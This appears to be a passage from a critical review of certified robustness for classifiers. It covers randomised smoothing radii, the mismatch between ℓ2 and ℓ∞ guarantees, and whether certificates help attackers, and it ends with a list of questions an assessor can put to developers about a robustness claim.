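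A classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input is useless, but randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives it a certified radius of about 0.34 everywhere. This is a good reason never to report a certified fraction without the accuracy. Research tables that include only examples the classifier labels correctly don't have this problem.

A certificate can give much weaker protection when the attacker uses a different distance. For an image with 3,072 values, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is more than three times as large, and covering it would take a Euclidean radius of about 1.74. Cullen and colleagues write that an attacker can negate any certificate by switching to another distance. That claim is too strong, because their own formula gives the radius that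 remains protected, and a developer can check whether it is enough. Rotating or shifting the image is a more serious problem, because even a small rotation can be a large change under all of these distances.

Certificates could help an attacker. Someone who learns that an image has a certified radius of 0.3 doesn't need to search for a counterexample any closer than that. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted people to see certificates. This is sensible for the radius of an individual input, especially if the weights are secret too, because an attacker who has the weights can often calculate the radius. Publishing the certified fraction of a whole test set reveals much less.

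In response to the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, the paper argues that the word "guarantee" leads users to neglect other protection. This is plausible, but the paper supports it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees and offers no study of people who relied on a certificate. The paper makes a good case for more careful claims and for keeping other security measures in place, but it gives little reason to do without certificates.

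The most useful suggestion for a system designer is to act on missing certificates. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable information a user can currently act on. A system can apply this by declining to classify any input it can't certify.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who has to accept or reject a robustness claim can ask the developers:

1. Is the certified classifier identical to the installed one, including the preparation of the input, the number format and any smoothing? The developers should be able to run some of the test images on the installed system and get the same labels.
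2. Who chose the examples, from what larger collection, and how many did they discard?
3. What real disturbance does the radius represent, and who measured it?
4. How many examples are undecided, and does the system still meet its target if all of them count as failures?
5. Can the developers produce the counterexamples? The assessor can run a few of them on the classifier and look at which labels they change.
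6. How many examples have a certificate and a wrong label, and which of these errors could injure someone?
7. What are the results for the rarest and most dangerous conditions, and how many examples do they rest on?
8. If the claim covers all inputs, does it allow declining, set a confidence threshold or apply only to certain regions? If there is no such restriction, the assessor can try to refute it by bisection.
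9. What does the system do at an input just inside the boundary and at one just outside it, and are both actions safe there?
10. How long can the system go without an answer, and has anyone tested the fallback for that long?
11. Could someone profit from making the system decline?
12. Which changes to the weights, the camera, the hardware or the operational domain end the validity of the claim, and who checks for them?
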